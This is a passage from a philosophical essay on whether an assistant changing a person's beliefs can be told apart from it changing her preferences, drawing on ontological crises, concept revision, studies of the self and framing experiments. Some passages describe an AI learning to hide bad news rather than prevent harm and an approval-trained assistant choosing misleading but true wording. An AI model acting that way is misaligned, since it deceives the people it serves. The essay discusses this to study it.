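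Suppose a man writes in 1960 that doctors may take his organs only once he is dead. In 1985, an accident destroys his brain, but a ventilator keeps his heart beating. The doctors know every relevant fact about his body and want to respect his wish.

If the world fixes what "dead" refers to, he meant whatever had really happened to the people everyone called dead. Supporters of the brain criterion said that what had happened to them was the end of the organism as a whole, which permanent failure of the brain brings about. If they are right, the man is dead, and taking his organs is what he agreed to. If he had believed in 1960 that a dead man's heart could not be beating, he would have been wrong about death.

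If the man's own criteria determine what "dead" means in his document, and those criteria were the traditional ones, he is still alive in the sense he meant, and taking his organs violates his wish. If he had read about the Harvard proposal in 1970 and accepted it, he would have agreed to something new without changing a word of the document.

Even the view that the world fixes reference gives an answer only if ordinary deaths have one relevant thing in common. Heart, lungs and brain usually stop within minutes of one another, so we cannot tell from ordinary deaths which organ's failure mattered. The neurologist Alan Shewmon reported in 1998 that some bodies with no brain function had survived on ventilators for months, and one for more than 14 years. This counts against the claim that an organism cannot function as an integrated whole without a brain, and supporters of the brain-death criterion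 have since offered other reasons for it. Putnam himself noted that "jade" covers two different minerals. Someone who wanted jade before anyone could tell the two apart had no hidden preference for either.

On either view, the man's case can pass the third test of a clean separation, which is whether we can still use the earlier preference to judge outcomes. If what counts as death depends on facts about the world, we apply his wish to what he was in fact referring to, and if it depends on his own criteria, we use the ones he had in 1960. Each view leads to an answer, but the answers are opposite, so an observer has to choose a theory of reference before saying whether the doctors respected his wish.

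### Changing a concept on purpose

The Harvard committee justified its definition of death partly on practical grounds, including the burden on families and hospitals and the controversy that older criteria caused over obtaining organs for transplants. The philosopher Sally Haslanger defends deliberate revision of this kind, which she calls "ameliorative". She recommends asking what we want a concept for and then choosing the definition that best serves that purpose. In 2000, she proposed defining "woman" partly in terms of social subordination, because she wanted a concept that would help people identify and fight injustice.

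A person can revise a concept in this way without learning anything new about the things it covers or coming to want anything new for its own sake. She decides to revise it for a purpose, and that purpose is itself a preference. We can therefore judge the revision by something she already wanted. Suppose the woman wanted a concept of cruelty in order to protect animals from needless suffering. If an assistant persuaded her to reserve the word for acts of malice, the fish dinner would become acceptable, but the concept would no longer serve that purpose.

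This moves the problem to the purpose, which she also states in concepts that she may revise, such as "needless" and "suffering". A deliberate revision also doesn't always change what a concept is about. Haslanger has used ideas like Putnam's to argue that a revision that sounds radical can reveal what people were talking about all along. An observer may find it hard to tell whether someone has decided to adopt a definition or discovered something about an old concept.

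### When the features of a concept come apart

Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the theorem about irrational agents, describes a more basic difficulty that he calls "model splintering". People often define a concept by several features that occur together in every situation they know. When some of these features occur without the others in a new situation, or under a better model of the world, the old definition no longer determines what falls under the concept.

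The woman's concept of cruelty might have two such features. In the cases she met as a child, people who hurt animals also meant to hurt them.

| Act | Causes pain | Done in order to hurt | Cruel if pain matters | Cruel if intention matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kicking a dog for fun | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stroking a cat | No | No | No | No |
| Leaving fish to suffocate on a trawler | Yes (supposing that fish feel pain) | No | Yes | No |
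| Kicking a dog to hurt it, not knowing that it is under anaesthetic | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Both definitions fit every judgement she made as a child, but they give different answers about the trawler, and so about whether the dinner is worth −15 or 5. She could also count an act as cruel only if it has both features, or if it has either, so four definitions fit. If she adds a third feature, such as the victim's helplessness, there are eight possible combinations of features. If her past cases had either all three features or none, they settle only two of these combinations and leave six open, so 2⁶ = 64 definitions fit. Most of these would be silly, but several would be reasonable.

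The third test fails here. We can keep applying a person's old criteria after she has dropped them if they give a clear answer, but this woman's old criteria support two answers about the trawler, and nothing in her old preference favours one over the other. If an assistant leads her to settle on intention, we cannot say that it has corrected or misled her about what she wanted.

Levari and colleagues found that people's answers about ambiguous cases depend on which other cases they have been seeing. If someone had asked her about trawlers, she might have called suffocation cruel after a week of reading about well-kept farms, but not after a week of reading about badly kept ones. We could say that she had an answer all along if she would have given the same one however the question came up.

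*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay about how a future AI might acquire its desires, adds a reason why people overlook the problem. It describes concepts as fuzzy bundles of associations that change as people learn and think about the world. People faced with a strange new case usually think it over, consult their moral feelings from several angles, and arrive at a view. Many of the words they use are also largely synonyms for "good" or "bad", as when someone calls himself firm and somebody else obstinate. Asking whether something is an example of "human flourishing" then mostly means asking whether it seems good. The phrase seems easy to apply to new cases because people use their own feelings to apply it. The essay warns that an AI without such feelings could apply the same phrase in ways that people would find blatantly wrong.

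"Cruel" is such a word. When the woman wonders whether suffocation on a trawler is cruel, she may partly be asking herself how much she minds it. If so, her reaction to the trawler settles both what her concept of cruelty covers and what she prefers, and an assistant that changed the reaction would change both at once.

The difficulty arises only in cases that reasonable definitions of cruelty classify differently. Kicking a dog for fun is cruel under all of them. If an assistant got someone to deny that while she still said she was against cruelty, we could say, without first deciding whether cruelty is defined by pain or by intention, that the assistant had led her away from what she wanted.

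## When the things a person cares about turn out not to exist as supposed

When the woman wondered whether suffocating fish was cruel, her picture of the world still contained fish, fishermen and pain. An ontological shift is a deeper change because it alters the basic kinds of thing in a person's world model. The person may then have preferences about something that the new model doesn't include.

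de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, named this predicament with artificial agents in mind. Suppose a programmer gives an agent the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, it can no longer work out which states of the room meet the goal.

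### The robot that collects coins

Wei Dai gives a simpler example. A robot searches its owner's house for spare change. Its world model consists of everyday objects that obey school physics, plus crude psychology for the people and pets. Its utility function takes such objects as input. Then a prankster replaces the world model with one based on particle physics. The utility function now receives a list of particles instead of a list of coins, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

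When the robot learns an ordinary fact, such as that there is no coin under the sofa, some states already in its model drop to a probability of zero, and its utility function still assigns a number to each of the others. After the prankster's upgrade, all the probability belongs to states that have no number, so the robot's preferences no longer work, even though the prankster changed only its beliefs.

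Dai thinks that people are in a similar position. In their everyday models, Self, Other People and Dumb Matter are basic kinds of thing. The amount of pain someone feels works like a tag attached to that person, and a selfish person treats the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. A world model made of particles has no such tags or labels, so an agent using one would need a detailed physical description of itself before it could even be selfish.

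The person who refuses the fish dinner has the same difficulty. She assigns −15 when a fish is tagged "in pain", but no list of particles includes that tag.

According to Dai, people mostly avoid the crisis by continuing to think in terms of selves, other people and things, and using physics only when it helps them predict something. He considers this rather clever because they don't have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain or as themselves. But he doubts it would work in a future where people had many copies of themselves or merged into group minds.

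Dai also doubts that a better solution must exist. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would want their values to be translated into the new model according to some principle. But evolution put the old model together piecemeal, and perhaps no translation is principled enough. In that case, he says, nihilism might be a legitimate response, and we should not assume that everything will turn out morally normal.

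One reply is that something can exist without being fundamental. People who learn that apples are made of atoms go on eating apples, and a woman can want fish to be free of pain without wanting pain to be a fundamental ingredient of the universe. This seems right, and it makes the problem much less alarming, but it shows only that her preference may be translatable into physical terms. She still needs to know which physical patterns count as pain, and people disagree about that when they argue over whether fetuses or fish feel it.

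Her own mind cannot supply the translation, because it would translate what she thinks is happening, and she cares about what is actually happening. The physical world causes her to form a picture of it, and her utility function assigns a number to that picture, so one could combine the two steps and assign the number directly to the physical world. But if an assistant fooled her into thinking that a suffering fish felt nothing, this procedure would assign her dinner a value of 5.

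### de Blanc's translation

de Blanc looks for a translation by comparing the structure of the two models. His method constructs a map, φ, from states of the new model to states of the old one. The map can be uncertain, so that one new state corresponds to several old states with different probabilities. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states t that it corresponds to:

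U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t), over all old states t

To choose φ, the method also constructs a second map in the opposite direction and looks for the pair of maps that makes the two models agree most closely. If the agent translates a state into the other model, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as if it had stayed in the first model. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensory data. De Blanc measures the mismatch with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and minimizes the total.

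He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The table gives the best map from ten runs of the search. The last column shows an added variation in which the agent's original goal was to stand second from the left.

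| New location | Matching old location | Worth if the goal was the right end | Worth if the goal was second from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the answer most people would expect, which is to stand at the new right end. For the other goal, it assigns the middle location half the full value. Although this number looks like a probability, the agent has no uncertainty, since it knows it is in the middle of a corridor with five locations. Nor did it previously have a half-strength preference for the middle, because there was no middle location.

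Something similar could happen with pain. Suppose biologists replace "in pain" and "not in pain" with three states of a fish's nerves, and the intermediate state matches each of the old ones equally well. A dinner made from a fish in that state would be worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−15) = −5 to the woman, so she would refuse it. Yet she might know everything about the fish's nerves and never have had an opinion about fish halfway between pain and its absence. Her refusal would depend on the weight of 0.5, which came from neither her beliefs nor her earlier preferences.

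de Blanc presents his method as ad hoc and hopes that others will improve on it. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and is not practical for large ones. It also looks for the best available match, which might still be a poor one. A designer could refuse any translation with too large a mismatch, but would have to decide how large is too large.

### Values that point at nothing

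The corridor is an easy case because both models have a right-hand end. The alignment researcher John Wentworth asks what happens when something a person values corresponds to nothing in a better model. In *The Pointers Problem*, he first points out that human values depend on the true state of latent variables, such as other people's happiness. He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and learns from how she ranks them. If she ranks worlds low when she sees mass graves in the news, the AI may learn to prefer worlds where the killing never makes the news.

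If a person wants a killing not to happen, an AI acting for her should aim at the actual state of the world. But her values depend on variables in her own model of the world, and these may not match anything real. Wentworth asks, "What if I value the happiness of ghosts?" Someone with this value doesn't merely want to think that ghosts are happy. Yet if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world would make it true that they are.

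Wentworth asks which features of the world, or of another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Some variables clearly correspond to something. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs in many places, and an alien with a very different world model could notice that examining one tree helps to predict what another will be like. Ghosts and perpetual motion machines probably correspond to nothing. Wentworth concludes that an AI helping someone who cares about such things may predict badly if it uses her model, but if it uses a better one, her utility function may have no inputs.

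This also weakens the rule about honesty. Saying that an assistant deceived the woman about fish pain assumes there is a fact about the fish that her belief fails to match. If her concept of pain corresponds to nothing in the best account of fish, there is no such fact, and neither 0.4 nor 0.2 is the more accurate probability. To decide whether the assistant misled her, an observer would first have to find out what she meant by pain.

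Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, discusses a less exotic example. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. An AI with a detailed model of all those links might have no variable for depression, yet people would still want its help in getting rid of their depression. The AI should not just convince them that depression has been cured, or treat them less effectively by falling back on their cruder model.

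The old preference seems to survive fairly well here. Someone who wants to be free of depression presumably wants to sleep, enjoy things and stop feeling worthless, and the new model still contains all of these. She could tell whether a treatment that broke the links between her symptoms had given her what she wanted. A person loses little by giving up a variable that stands for a cluster of things she also cares about separately.

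### Four reactions to the news that there are no ghosts

Ghosts are a harder case, though Demski notes that their absence alone is not a problem, since there would be no unhappy ghosts to cheer up. He therefore imagines a person whose whole community tries to please its ancestors' ghosts, and who explains why honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives matter in terms of how the ghosts would feel.

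Suppose such a man could gain something worth 5 to him by lying to his brother about an inheritance. He believes the lie would distress their grandparents' ghosts, which he counts as a loss of 20, so lying is worth −15 to him. Then he learns there are no ghosts.

He might drop every value he had justified by ghosts and keep only the others, such as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Lying is now worth +5 to him, so he lies. According to the standard theory, this reaction preserves his preferences best. His refusal to lie was a derived preference that depended on a belief he no longer holds, and he has applied his old utility function to the new facts. But his brother would probably say that he had become a different man.

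He might instead drop the explanation but still refuse to lie. He then ranks his options as before. Part of his behaviour has survived because one of his basic preferences has changed, and he now wants honesty for its own sake or for some new reason.

Finally, Demski suggests that he could be selective, trying to work out which values he would have come to anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had warped. This seems the most sensible reaction, but his old preferences cannot guide it, because they include the warped ones. He has to ask what he would have valued if he had grown up without believing in ghosts, and there may be many answers, depending on what his community would have believed instead.

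He could also decide that pleasing his ancestors never required them to still exist, and that it means living as they would have wished. He would then be revising his concept of pleasing them, and whether the revision preserves what he wanted depends on the same dispute about what determines a word's meaning.

Which of these reactions is faithful also depends on whether the man was right about his own reasons. People sometimes adopt a belief because it suits an attitude they already have, as Hopkins and colleagues suggested about estimates of the number of immigrants. If he always cared about his brother and the ghosts were only his explanation for it, refusing to lie is the faithful reaction. While he believed in ghosts, he would have made the same choices whichever reason was the real one.

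It would help to ask the man beforehand what he would do if there were no ghosts. If he had a settled answer, Demski would see little difficulty, because the man's beliefs and values would already cover the case. But Demski's man would not trust his own answer. He can predict that he would find something to believe and do, but he has no confidence that it would be good. He would want to think carefully first, or to know what a wiser version of himself would conclude. An assistant that persuaded him there were no ghosts would have told him the truth, but it could still take advantage of whichever reaction came first.

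Losing a belief in ghosts may not be a severe case. *Ontological Crisis*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example of such a crisis, since a believer's goals can suddenly seem obsolete. Dai disagrees, saying that a world of gods, selves, other people and dumb matter is not very different from the same world with the number of gods set to zero. He is right that the believer's model needs little repair. A utility function can easily assign a value to worlds without gods or ghosts. But a person may never have decided what that value should be, so the man can be at a loss even though only one kind of thing has disappeared from his model.

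### Kosoy's fixed model

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a way to keep beliefs and preferences separate in such cases. She thinks it is a mistake to assume a person has one fixed, faulty model of the world. People learn, so their starting point is better seen as a prior, a probability distribution over many hypotheses about the world. The question is then how one utility function could apply to all of them.

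Her answer has two layers. At the bottom is a coarse model with a set of states, and utility is defined on these and nothing else. The coarse model says only roughly what follows from each action, allowing a range of probabilities where an ordinary model would give one, so that many detailed worlds can fit it. Above it are the hypotheses. Each is a more detailed model that comes with an interpretation, ι, which assigns every detailed state to a coarse one. The interpretation has to respect how things change: when the detailed world moves from one state to another, the coarse model must allow the corresponding move. The utility of a detailed state s is the utility r of the coarse state it belongs to:

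U(s) = r(ι(s))

de Blanc's agent adopts a new model first and then searches for a way back to the old one. Kosoy's agent never considers a model that lacks a way back, so its utility function always has an input.

In the fish example, the coarse model might have only two states, "pain" if a fish suffered for the dinner and "no pain" if none did. Suppose a fish's nerves react strongly to a hook. One hypothesis is that this reaction is pain. Another is that pain requires brain structures that fish lack, so the same reaction belongs to the "no pain" state.

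| Hypothesis | Probability | Coarse state of the hooked fish | Worth of the dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nerve reaction is pain | 0.4 | Pain | −15 |
| Pain requires structures that fish lack | 0.6 | No pain | 5 |

The expected utility is −3, as it was at the start. The apparent puzzle about translating "pain" into biology is now uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Anything she learns about the nature of pain changes the probabilities but not r. By design, the proposal also passes the third test of a clean separation, because her original preference assigns a number to every world she could come to believe in.

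This is a gain because it shows that a person can care about things she cannot observe, discover that her first ideas about them were badly wrong, and keep the same preferences throughout. An assistant could also adopt her prior along with her utility function, so that its plans made sense from her point of view. Kosoy suggests that the assistant could still do better than she does because it would have other ways of observing and acting, including access to a computer.

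Changes in belief become hard to distinguish from changes in preference if the two hypotheses in the table predict exactly the same observations. They might agree about every nerve and movement of the fish, and differ only over whether to call the result pain. No experiment could then change the woman's 0.4, though she might find one hypothesis simpler. Kosoy acknowledges that her proposal leaves open what such an agent can be expected to learn. If an assistant talked the woman down from 0.4 to 0.2 without any evidence, this would count as a change of belief in the formalism. But it would also have what was supposed to be the mark of a changed preference, because no fact she could discover would show that the new belief was worse than the old one.

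The proposal also requires the coarse model never to change, which is a strong assumption about people. If the man's coarse model contains ghosts who must be either happy or unhappy, he can never conclude that there are none, because every hypothesis open to him must include something that counts as a ghost. If his coarse model does allow for a world without ghosts, it must already contain the value he puts on honesty in such a world, and he would have no reason to distrust his reaction to the news. Demski's man, however, can conclude that there are no ghosts, and he does have reason to distrust his reaction.

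A defender could say that the man has a coarse model but doesn't know what is in it, and that he would find out by stopping to think. This may be right, since people often seem to discover what they care about. But sometimes they seem to be making up their minds, and it is hard to see what evidence would show that the answer was already there.

### Parfit and the Tibetan monastics

de Blanc ended his paper by calling for research on how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. There is not much of it, but the self is a good place to look, since it is one of Dai's three basic kinds of thing and some people have come to deny that it exists in the way most others suppose.

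The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that whether some future person will be you depends only on physical and psychological continuity, such as links of memory and character, and not on a soul or any further fact. *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* (Wilkinson, 2023) quotes his account of how this view affected him. His life had seemed like a glass tunnel through which he moved faster every year towards darkness. When he changed his view, the walls disappeared. Other people seemed closer, and he cared less about the rest of his own life and about his death.

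If we take Parfit at his word, a philosophical argument changed what he thought a person was, and this weakened one of his most basic concerns. But this is one man's self-report, and he welcomed the effect. Wilkinson distinguishes the claim that such a view makes it rational to care less about death from the claim that it actually makes people care less. Parfit seems to have believed both.

*Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tested the second claim on people whose tradition teaches something close to Parfit's view. The researchers surveyed Tibetan Buddhist monastics from monasteries in India, lay Tibetans in northern India, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans recruited online. They also asked 30 senior monastic scholars to answer some of the questions as a good Buddhist should. Buddhist philosophers hold that people fear death because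 of the illusion of a lasting self, so the researchers predicted that the monastics would fear it least.

In the first surveys, 520 people rated how similar they expected to be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that they had a core self that stayed the same. Nearly 1,600 people then completed a questionnaire about what frightened them about dying a year from now. Four of its 31 items concerned the annihilation of the self.

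| Group | Similarity to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (non-religious) |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 |
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 |
| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | not reported | 1.53 | 2.23 |

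The monastics denied the self more firmly than anyone else. All of them rated their similarity to themselves in five years' time as zero, and 95 per cent said they coped with the thought of death by reminding themselves that no self stays the same. Yet they were far more afraid of the self's destruction than any other group. The paper's abstract overstates this as a greater fear of death, since the monastics' scores on the questionnaire as a whole did not differ significantly from those of most other groups.

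The monastics were also less generous in an imaginary dilemma. Participants imagined that they had six months to live and could take the only dose of a medicine that would give them another six months. If they declined it, a stranger with the same disease would get it. They were asked how much longer the medicine would have to let the stranger live before they would give it up. Among the monastics, 72 per cent would keep it even if it gave the stranger more than five years, compared with 34 per cent of Hindus, 31 per cent of non-religious Americans and 26 per cent of Christians. The researchers did not ask lay Buddhists this question.

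Nichols and colleagues checked whether the monastics simply had less faith in an afterlife, and found that they did not. Their explanation is that memory and anticipation give everyone a powerful sense of being the same person from childhood to old age, and that doctrine cannot remove it. They point to the autobiography of the Tibetan yogi Milarepa, who describes years later how he was overcome with grief on finding his mother's bones, and gives no sign of thinking that it happened to someone else. But doctrine may be able to remove the belief that the self continues from one life to the next. A monastic would then face the end of the only self he still feels he has, while Christians and Hindus expect theirs to survive.

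The study's result would not entirely surprise Buddhist philosophers. They distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate one that only long meditation can remove. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators.

This fits Dai's description of people who keep their old picture and patch it. The monastics sincerely stated the new doctrine when asked, and even used it to reassure themselves, but their fear still seems to have been about the old self. Those who strongly agreed that they feared "the loss and destruction of the self" were afraid of losing something they had just denied having. Kosoy could say that the self was part of a coarse model that no doctrine had altered. But neither account predicts that the monastics would be more afraid than other people.

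The study does not show that the doctrine caused the fear. It did not randomly assign people to monasteries, and those who fear annihilation may be more likely to enter one. Wilkinson suggests that regular meditation on dying could make death more vivid. He also suggests that someone who thinks of life as a succession of short-lived selves may have more reason to be afraid, because he will lose them one after another. *Death and Happiness*, a 2025 ethnographic study of Tibetan practice, describes practitioners who fear death because they understand it intimately, and who use that fear to pursue enlightenment. If the same is true of the study's participants, a high score could mean that their training worked. But the scholars thought that a good Buddhist should score 2.23, which counts against this interpretation.

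The results of the medicine dilemma are also open to interpretation, because the monastics may have been more honest than the other groups about what they would do, or may have believed that a monastic's life does more good than a stranger's. Nichols and colleagues doubt the first explanation, since it would mean that all three other groups were less honest, but they accept that only further studies could rule out either. They also note that they studied only one Buddhist tradition.

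Parfit and the monastics came to similar views about the self but reported opposite feelings about losing it. Both pieces of evidence are weak, but they make it hard to believe that the change of view alone determines what a person will go on to want. Knowing only that someone had stopped believing in a lasting self would not be enough to predict whether he would care more or less about his own death.

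### Giving up free will

Belief in free will is another test case, and psychologists have run experiments on it. Many people want criminals to suffer because they deserve it, and not only to deter others. This wish seems to presuppose that the criminals acted freely, so someone who concludes that nobody has free will should find that it no longer applies to anyone.

Shariff and colleagues reported in 2014 that people's desire for retribution weakens when they doubt free will. People who had read a passage arguing against free will recommended shorter prison sentences for an imaginary offender, and students became less retributive after a course in neuroscience. In 2022, Genschow and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Reading such passages did lower people's belief in free will, but the researchers found no good evidence that it changed anything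 further, such as how people behaved or judged others. In an earlier study by the same group, the passages also lowered professional judges' belief in free will, but the punishments the judges chose stayed much the same.

The passages reduced belief in free will only slightly, and someone who is a little less sure of it has not gone through an ontological shift. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about a person who gives up the idea altogether.

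They may also have changed a belief that punishment doesn't depend on. Monroe, Brady and Malle found in 2017 that people's moral judgements followed whether they thought the particular offender had been able to choose, not their general belief in free will. A judge who has just read that free will is an illusion can still distinguish a man who planned a robbery from one who was forced into it at gunpoint.

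## Descriptions and expectations that create the preference they announce

The passages about free will argued for a conclusion, but people's choices can also change when they hear the same facts in different words. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read how many people each programme would save, and another read how many would die.

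| Description | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will | 22% | 78% |

Saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, so both groups of students had the same options. Yet most students avoided the gamble when the options were described as lives saved and took it when they were described as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university teachers and physicians.

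Psychologists call this a framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman explain it with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risks. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost adds less than the one before. As an illustration, let the value of a gain be the square root of the number of lives, and let a loss be the same with a minus sign. Saving 200 people is then worth about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2. In terms of deaths, a certain loss of 400 people comes to −20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 comes to about −16.3, so the gamble now looks better. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities and makes losses count for more than gains.)

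This is hard to match to either of the two quantities in the fish dinner example. Both groups read that the estimates were exact, so they seem to have had the same beliefs about the programmes, and presumably the same basic preference for fewer deaths. Savage's model cannot represent the difference, because it assigns utilities to consequences and the consequences are identical. One could assign utilities to descriptions instead, but then the utility function would no longer rank outcomes.

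Tversky and Kahneman compare framing to looking at two mountains from different places. The nearer one may look taller, but their real heights stay the same. The comparison suggests that people have a real preference that the wording distorts, and this seems right for one of their other problems. They offered 150 people two choices at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73 per cent took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together amount to a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. Only 3 per cent picked the opposite pair, which offers a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750. When another 86 people saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the pair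 with the larger gain and smaller loss.

Those people wanted more money all along, and the separate descriptions led them to a mistake that a fuller description exposes. A fuller description does not settle the disease problem. It would state that 200 people will be saved and 400 will die, but neither programme gives the better result in every outcome, so the reader still has to choose. A student whose choice would change with the wording is inconsistent, but we cannot say which of her two answers is wrong.

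### What a choice of words reveals

One response is that the students did learn something different. Sher and McKenzie (2008), in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, point out that a listener learns what a speaker said and also that the speaker chose to say it that way. Two descriptions can therefore be logically equivalent, in that neither can be true without the other, and still give her different information. Let C be a fact that matters to her choice. If speakers use description A more often when C is true than when it is false, and otherwise use the equivalent description B, then by Bayes's rule:

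P(C | the speaker uses A) > P(C | the speaker uses B)

Sher and McKenzie tested whether speakers behave like this by having people roll a die six times and report the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The researchers had weighted some of the dice so that the rarer colour came up often. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83 per cent of people reported the number of black rolls if black was the rare colour, but only 36 per cent did so if it was the common one. People tend to mention whatever is more frequent than they expected.

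A listener can use this to infer which colour is rare. Suppose she knows that the result was three of each, and thinks black is equally likely to be the rare or the common colour. If she hears "black three times out of six", her probability that black is the rare colour should rise to 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or about 0.7. If she hears "white three times out of six", it should fall to about 0.2.

Listeners do seem to pick up such hints. In another experiment, people poured water from a full glass into an empty one. The researchers then asked for either the "half-full" or the "half-empty" glass. People who heard "half-empty" more often handed over the glass that had started full. Questionnaires afterwards suggested that participants had no idea what the experiment was about.

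This could explain why patients are more willing to accept a treatment with an 80 per cent survival rate than one with a 20 per cent mortality rate. A patient who doesn't know what rates are normal can reasonably take the word "mortality" as a sign that this treatment kills more people than most. A speaker's wording can also convey an opinion. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a research team to a supervisor. Some had read that the team was brilliant and took on very hard projects, and others that it was incompetent. Both teams had the same success rate, but people were much more likely to report the brilliant team's successes than the incompetent team's.

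If framing works because a speaker's choice of words conveys information, it changes preferences by changing beliefs. Suppose the assistant can truthfully say either that 80 per cent of a supplier's fish die at once or that 20 per cent of them suffocate. The first description makes the woman think that the supplier is better than most, which strengthens her derived preference for its fish. However, an assistant trained on her approval would learn to use the favourable wording for every supplier, so its choice of words would carry no information about any of them. If she interpreted that choice as she would an ordinary speaker's, a true statement would give her a false belief. An honesty rule could cover this if it forbade misleading statements as well as false ones.

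Two other explanations of the same effects do not require the listener to form any belief about the speaker. The traditional one, described by Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), is that people rate ground beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat" because "lean" has more pleasant associations. Leong and colleagues (2017) describe another, query theory, in which the word "lean" leads people to look for favourable evidence first and so retrieve more of it. The effect is closer to a change in what Dietrich and List call motivational salience, since the person's attention moves to different features of the same beef.

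One could compare the explanations by telling people that a coin toss had decided the wording. The effect should disappear if people were drawing conclusions from the speaker's choice of words, but remain if the words work through associations. Sher and McKenzie show that a rational listener would often respond to wording as people do, but not that people respond this way because they draw conclusions from the speaker's choice.

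The reply is also much less secure for the disease problem than for beef or surgery. Sher and McKenzie write that "we do not know" whether wording conveys important information in problems of this kind. They report a suggestive early result from a study in which people read a full description of the programmes, said which they preferred, and then described them to an imaginary committee. Among those who preferred the certain option, 81 per cent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member who initially gave a probability of 0.5 that the speaker preferred the certain option could therefore raise it to about 0.63 on hearing "saved", or lower it to about 0.27 on hearing "die".

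But most people in that experiment described the gamble in terms of both lives and deaths, whatever they preferred. Each student in the original experiment read about both options described only in lives or only in deaths, and Sher and McKenzie note that this may convey something different. In their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, they again call the question open for risky choices.

Even if the wording hints at what the speaker prefers, the hint explains the result only if students were willing to follow it. The share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points between the two descriptions. It is hard to believe that, with 600 lives at stake and the exact figures in front of them, so many students would defer to the unstated opinion of whoever wrote the questionnaire. Some of the effect may be a change of belief, but a good part of it is probably a preference that did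 not exist until the student read one of the descriptions.

### Vinegar in the beer

Expectations can also change what an experience is like. In a 1964 experiment, Allison and Uhl found that people rated the same beers differently when they could see the labels. That alone doesn't show that the labels changed how the beers tasted, because the drinkers may have wanted to pick the "right" beer or stay loyal to their usual brand.

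Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006) separated these possibilities in *Try It, You'll Like It*. They offered pub customers samples of an ordinary beer and of "MIT brew", the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group never learned about the vinegar, a second learned about it before tasting, and a third learned about it after tasting but before saying which beer they preferred.

The third group helps show whether the belief about the vinegar changes the tasting itself or only the judgment. If people use the belief only in judging, for example because they think that nobody with any taste would prefer such a beer, it should affect both informed groups about equally, since both had it by the time they gave their verdict. If it changes the tasting, it should affect only the people who had it while they drank.

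The results favoured the second possibility. Lee and colleagues surveyed a separate group, 80 per cent of whom expected vinegar to make beer taste worse. Yet about 60 per cent of those who tasted the two beers without knowing about the vinegar preferred MIT brew. Learning about it before tasting reduced that share by a statistically significant amount, but the slight drop among those who learned afterwards was not significant. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Strange Brew*, the researchers had expected telling people beforehand to put them off and were surprised that telling them afterwards did not.

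Tyler Williams (2007) raises several doubts about this conclusion in *The Effects of Expectations on Perception*. The two groups who drank without knowing about the vinegar had still heard the name "MIT brew", which may have sounded like an interesting speciality next to an ordinary Budweiser. People who knew about the vinegar may also have swallowed quickly to avoid tasting it, in which case the belief changed how they drank but not their sense of taste.

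Williams ran a similar experiment at a free lemonade stand in Somerville, Massachusetts, with two drinks, one slightly diluted, that were both called "samples of lemonade". Among the 75 people who could choose between them, 50 per cent of those who never learned the difference preferred the diluted one, as did 54 per cent of those who learned it before tasting and 60 per cent of those who learned it afterwards. None of the differences between these groups was statistically significant.

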